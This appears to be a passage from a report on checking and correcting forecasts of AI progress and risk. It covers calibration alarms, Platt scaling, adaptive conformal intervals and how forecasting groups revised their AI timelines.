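With two groups of about equal size, roughly five people succeeded in one and four in the other. The trial was therefore too small to rule out a modest benefit from the models, but a 27% success rate would have meant about twenty successes. The respondents had greatly overestimated how much the models would help.

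The experts' forecasts erred in opposite directions on two indicators of biological risk. AI passed the written virology test years earlier than they expected, but then gave novices less practical help in the trial than they expected. Whether the experts seem too complacent or too worried about the risk therefore depends on which indicator a monitor uses. A trial with newer models could also produce a different result.

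The respondents said that if 25% of novices with language models succeeded in a later trial and only 5% of those without, their median estimate of outbreak risk for 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. They expected 7% of novices with language models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Repeating the trial would test these expected success rates directly, but estimating outbreak risk from laboratory success would still require judgement.

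After learning the real result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second time lowered their estimates of outbreak risk, 30 did not change them, and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A decrease makes sense for people who had expected more successes, but a single revision of this size provides almost no evidence about calibration.

An indicator is worth tracking only if forecasters disagree less once they know its result. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such indicators in a pilot that asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to at least triple in speed before 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap disappeared. They would have learned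 little from scores above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many already expected such scores by 2027.

The groups also gave probabilities for four extreme events in society, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed that progress became three or even ten times as fast, but the gap remained. With so few participants, these figures could easily have been different, but they suggest that a monitor could settle much of the disagreement about how fast AI will improve without reducing the disagreement about harm.

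### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

If people who forecast the next three years well also differed from others in their views about 2100, their record would give some reason to prefer those views. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with the probabilities they gave for various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

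One interpretation is that near-term records are weak evidence about long-run risk because the two kinds of forecast draw on different knowledge. A person can predict next year's benchmark scores by extending a trend, but no trend shows whether people will keep control of far more capable systems. The tournament's debates support this interpretation. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either the specialists or the superforecasters towards the other side. Their disagreement therefore probably doesn't depend on a few near-term facts.

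The alternative is that the sample was too small and too narrow to reveal a connection. Only a handful of the 38 questions concerned AI, where both groups had underestimated progress, and the others ranged over subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. An accuracy score based on so few outcomes contains a lot of luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

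With 169 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.30 would be expected to appear as only 0.15. The study could therefore easily have missed a moderate link between accuracy and beliefs about risk.

The biological survey is similarly inconclusive. The 15 people who forecast the trial best gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full sample. Parry and colleagues describe this difference as small, and it could easily be due to chance, because the middle half of the 15 estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

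The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run assessments are most credible. This is consistent with both interpretations, and under either one, analysts currently have no good grounds for giving some participants' catastrophe forecasts more weight because of their short-run scores. Even a strong correlation between short-run accuracy and catastrophe forecasts would have supported doing so only indirectly, since it would link accuracy to a belief about 2100 rather than to what happens by then.

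Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. They cover spending on computer research in the United States, labour-force participation in rich countries, and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, of which both groups expected about two. The institute plans to check whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over five to eight. If they weren't, there will be little reason to expect short-term accuracy to predict accuracy on questions about 2100.

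## What to do after an alarm

An alarm means the results would be surprising if the forecasts were calibrated. The cause may be a data error, a revised benchmark, one unexpected AI model or a real fault in the forecasts, and only a real fault calls for a correction. The analyst should check these causes in that order, because a correction fitted to bad data makes good forecasts worse.

### Checking the data and the measurement

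The analyst first rechecks the results that contributed most to the alarm, confirming the official resolution, the snapshot of the forecast and the direction of the coding for each. A time horizon entered in minutes instead of hours produces a large miss, and so does a "no" recorded as a "yes" on a question forecast at 3%. The forecasts themselves can also contain such errors. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), a summary of its research on forecasting bots, one bot maker lost roughly $500 in prize money because of a single bug on a rare question format.

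The analyst should also check a random sample of unremarkable results. Checking only the surprising ones removes the errors that made the panel look bad but leaves those that made it look good. If the alarm disappears after the record is corrected, data errors caused it.

The next step is to compare scores on the old and new versions of any measurement that has changed. The panel's probabilities need no correction if the alarm appears only on the new version, the misses begin on the date of the revision, and they affect only that benchmark.

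### One event or many

If the alarm survives both checks, the analyst groups the evidence by the event that produced it. In the running example, where the panel forecasts 30% and the sceptic bets on 50%, each question that resolves yes multiplies the evidence by 5/3. Six such questions resolved by one model release multiply it by 21. If the total evidence was 30, the other questions contributed a factor of only 1.4. Averaging the six factors instead of multiplying them counts the release once and reduces the total to 2.3, below the threshold of 20.

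If a single release settled six of the questions behind an alarm, the analyst should group those results and check the evidence again. If the evidence is no longer high, the alarm reflects one surprise, and the analyst should wait for results that the release did not influence before correcting anything. Evidence that stays high after grouping, or that comes from several unrelated events, suggests a problem with the forecasts. The analyst needs a reason to group results, such as a shared cause, because leaving out the six worst misses would weaken the case against any panel.

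### Level, confidence or category

A real fault in the forecasts can take several forms. The table shows average residuals for three of them in an invented panel. Every question is coded so that "yes" means faster progress.

| Fault | Benchmarks, forecasts below 50% | Benchmarks, above 50% | Revenue, below 50% | Revenue, above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in level | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
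| Excess confidence | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Benchmarks only | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |

For numerical forecasts, PIT values that cluster at one end indicate that the forecasts have become consistently too high or too low, and a U-shaped histogram of PIT values indicates that the forecast intervals are too narrow.

Real residuals are much noisier than those in the table. At a forecast of 30%, it takes about 84 independent questions for an average residual of 0.10 to be twice its standard error, and the table has four such groups. A small programme will often detect a problem without being able to tell which row of the table applies. It can then make a small correction to the overall level of its forecasts and wait for more data, since estimating a separate correction for each category would require far more.

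### Correcting the probabilities

The usual corrections for yes/no forecasts work on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps every corrected probability between 0 and 1:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

Changing a while leaving b at 1 corrects a shift in level by multiplying all the odds by the same number. Setting b below 1 corrects overconfidence by pulling forecasts towards 50%. Platt scaling estimates a and b by fitting a logistic regression of past outcomes on the stated log-odds. The formula is equivalent to the one Franck and colleagues use to describe bias and overconfidence, with δ = eᵃ and γ = b.

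| Stated probability | Odds multiplied by 1.5 | Confidence reduced (b = 0.6) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 15% | 20% |
| 30% | 39% | 38% | 47% |
| 70% | 78% | 62% | 71% |
| 95% | 97% | 85% | 90% |

The first two corrections are almost the same at 30%, but at 95% they move the forecast in opposite directions. If a panel has mostly forecast unlikely events, we can't tell from its record which one to apply, so correcting its rare high forecasts is guesswork.

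For numerical forecasts, the analyst can move all the quantiles up or down, or widen the intervals by multiplying each quantile's distance from the median by a constant factor. If a panel's 80% ranges contain only 60% of the results and the errors are bell-shaped, the ranges should be about 1.5 times as wide. For the earlier survey forecast with quantiles of 22, 30, 41, 55 and 70, multiplying the distances by 1.5 gives 12.5, 24.5, 41, 62 and 84.5. When benchmark scores are near 0% or 100%, the analyst can make the same adjustment to the log-odds of the score, which keeps the quantiles within those limits.

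### How much to correct

Suppose 10 of 20 events forecast at 30% happen. The raw correction replaces 30% with 50%, although a calibrated panel would see ten or more such events 5% of the time. A more cautious analyst treats the panel's own 30% as if it rested on 40 earlier questions:

(40 × 0.30 + 10) / (40 + 20) ≈ 37%

The table shows how much each choice adds to the expected Brier score on later questions, compared with forecasting the true rate.

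| True rate | No correction (30%) | Cautious correction (37%) | Raw correction (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| 40% | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0 |

The cautious correction is never far wrong, and the prior affects it less as data accumulate. If 100 of 200 events happened, the same prior would give 47%. The figure of 40 is a judgement about how miscalibrated panels usually are, so the analyst should choose it before seeing the results.

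The correction should be smaller when outcomes are correlated. If the 20 outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, and the corrected forecast is only 31%.

The timing of the alarm also exaggerates the error. In the running example, a plain test with a threshold of 20 can raise an alarm on the 20th question only if at least 12 events have happened. The observed rate is then 60% or more, even if the true rate is 50%. A correction fitted at that moment is therefore likely to be too large. Results that arrive after the alarm give a fairer estimate.

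The worst overcorrection happens when the panel and the analyst both correct the same error. If the panel hears about its misses and starts to say 50% where it used to say 30%, an analyst who still multiplies the odds by 7/3 will publish 70%. The panel and the analyst need to agree on which of them makes the correction.

If no alarm has gone off, a disappointing score is a poor reason to correct anything, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score badly by chance. In a simulation of 64 yes/no AI questions, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* found that such a forecaster would get a Brier score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

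### Measured gains

The most relevant evidence that recalibration helps comes from tournaments for AI forecasting bots. When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from two quarterly tournaments, the average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains were statistically significant. Perfectly correcting the imaginary panel's second-year forecasts, in which the 30% row was off by 20 points, would improve the panel's Brier score by 0.021.

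These bots answer many questions that resolve quickly. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* describes a tournament in which 44 bots competed on 402 questions in one quarter. In the Metaculus AI Progress tournament, by contrast, 69 questions resolved in about four years. With so few results, the error in estimating a and b could easily outweigh a gain of 0.016.

Recalibration also can't add knowledge the bot lacks. Platt scaling keeps forecasts in the same order as long as the slope b is positive, so if the bot ranked an unlikely event above a likely one, the recalibrated forecasts will too.

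### Adjusting intervals after every result

Another approach is to adjust the intervals continually, without waiting for an alarm. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a rule that widens the next interval after each miss and narrows it slightly after each hit. The analyst chooses a target miss rate α, such as 10%, and starts with a working miss rate α₁ of the same size. The analyst then publishes an interval at level 1 − αₜ for each forecast and updates the working rate when the result arrives:

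αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.1, one miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 1%, so the next interval is set at 99%. Nine hits in a row return the interval to 90%.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after T results, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

This holds no matter how the world changes or how dependent the errors are. The proof works because a working rate below zero produces an infinitely wide interval, which always contains the outcome. The table applies the formula to a target of 90% coverage.

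| Step size γ | Change in working miss rate after a miss | After a hit | Results needed to guarantee coverage within 5 points of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −0.45 points | +0.05 points | 3,620 |
| 0.05 | −4.5 points | +0.5 points | 380 |
| 0.1 | −9 points | +1 point | 200 |

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 to forecast the daily volatility of share prices, for which they had years of data. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, adaptive intervals kept roughly the right coverage during the 2008 financial crisis, while fixed intervals did not. With 69 results, a step size of 0.005 guarantees no minimum coverage. A step size of 0.1 guarantees coverage of at least about 75%, but two misses in a row would make the next nine intervals infinitely wide.

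The guarantee covers only the long-run average. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual conformal guarantee, which applies to each new forecast but requires the old and new data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Nine infinitely wide intervals followed by an empty one would achieve 90% coverage. A 90% average could also combine 100% coverage for revenue with 80% for benchmarks. If a panel's forecasts are always too low, widening the intervals will capture more of the results but won't correct the medians.

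Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, discuss the criticism that good coverage may come from intervals that are alternately too wide and too narrow. Their newer version of the method runs several step sizes in parallel and favours those that have recently worked best. They prove that its coverage error over shorter periods stays within bounds that depend on how fast conditions change.

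A rule that adjusts a panel's intervals using past results responds slowly when forecast horizons are long. A panel that makes a twelve-month forecast every month will issue eleven more before the first result can inform an adjustment. An analyst who uses such a rule should also keep testing the panel's original intervals, because the adjustment pushes long-run coverage towards the target whether or not the panel has improved.

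### How AI forecasters have used their own records

A forecaster revises a forecast by applying the same method to new evidence. Correcting the method changes how the forecaster turns evidence into probabilities, so it affects every later question. The AI Futures Project's 2026 updates include both.

The size of a forecast revision is a poor guide to whether the method has changed. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters brought their dates for the automated coder forward by more than a year. The project gave three reasons: it had switched to METR's new version of the time-horizon measurements, it had added newly tested models, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland now thought the horizon was doubling faster than every 5.5 months. These are mostly new inputs to an existing model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the dates became only slightly earlier, but the forecasters had changed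 the model and added evidence on company revenue and on "uplift", the extent to which AI speeds up its developers' work.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also use the pace of progress relative to their own scenario, *AI 2027*, as one way to forecast timelines. They first estimated that progress was moving at 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario places 24 months after publication would take 37 months. At their later estimate of 75%, it would take 32 months.

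Their result for uplift shows why forecasters should diagnose an error before correcting it. The AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was too high because a relevant METR study had not yet come out. According to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the low grade for uplift comes mostly from this change in the estimated level, and much less from slower growth. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster expects uplift to rise from 20% to 40%, and it actually rises from 5% to 25%. Uplift grew by 20 points, as forecast, but measured from the original 20% it seems to have grown by only 5, a quarter of the forecast, so it would be a mistake to respond by forecasting slower growth.

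Individuals may need different corrections from their group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a whole should not update much from overshooting, but that some individuals should, because those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give more aggressive benchmark forecasts. Among the AI Futures Project's staff, Jonas Vollmer did worst, relative to other respondents, on SWE-bench Verified, and Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, in each case by expecting too much progress. But all three did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median respondent expected, so lowering all their benchmark forecasts would probably be a mistake.

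### Starting again with a new version

After correcting a forecaster's method, the analyst should treat the forecaster as a new version and start a new detector for it from zero. The same applies after replacing the language model behind an automated forecaster, even if the instructions haven't changed. A revised forecast doesn't require a restart, because changing probabilities in response to news is part of what the detector tests.

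A forecast belongs to the version of the method that was in use when it was made. If a panel that forecasts twelve months ahead corrects its method in June, results for the old version's forecasts will keep arriving until the following June, and they belong in the old version's record. The analyst should keep that record public. Otherwise, a forecaster could erase a bad record by announcing a new version.

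The results used to fit the correction can't also test it, so the test has to use later forecasts. If 10 of 20 events forecast at 30% happen, changing those forecasts to 50% makes their average residual exactly zero, whether or not the correction improves later forecasts. Continuing to record the uncorrected forecasts lets the analyst compare the two versions on the same questions.

The error budget needs to carry over when the analyst restarts the detector. If each version gets a new test with a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, four calibrated versions can have an almost 20% chance of at least one false alarm between them. To keep the total at 5%, the analyst can allow 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the second and so on, by setting thresholds of 40, 80 and 160. In the running example, each doubling of the threshold adds about eight questions to the wait for an alarm.

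Shiryaev–Roberts detectors are easier to restart. With a threshold of 1,000, the expected number of false alarms over 1,000 questions is at most one, however often the analyst restarts the detector, as long as every version is calibrated. An institute that has set a 10% limit on its false discovery rate over 60 months should likewise count those months from the start of the programme and include the reports on earlier versions.
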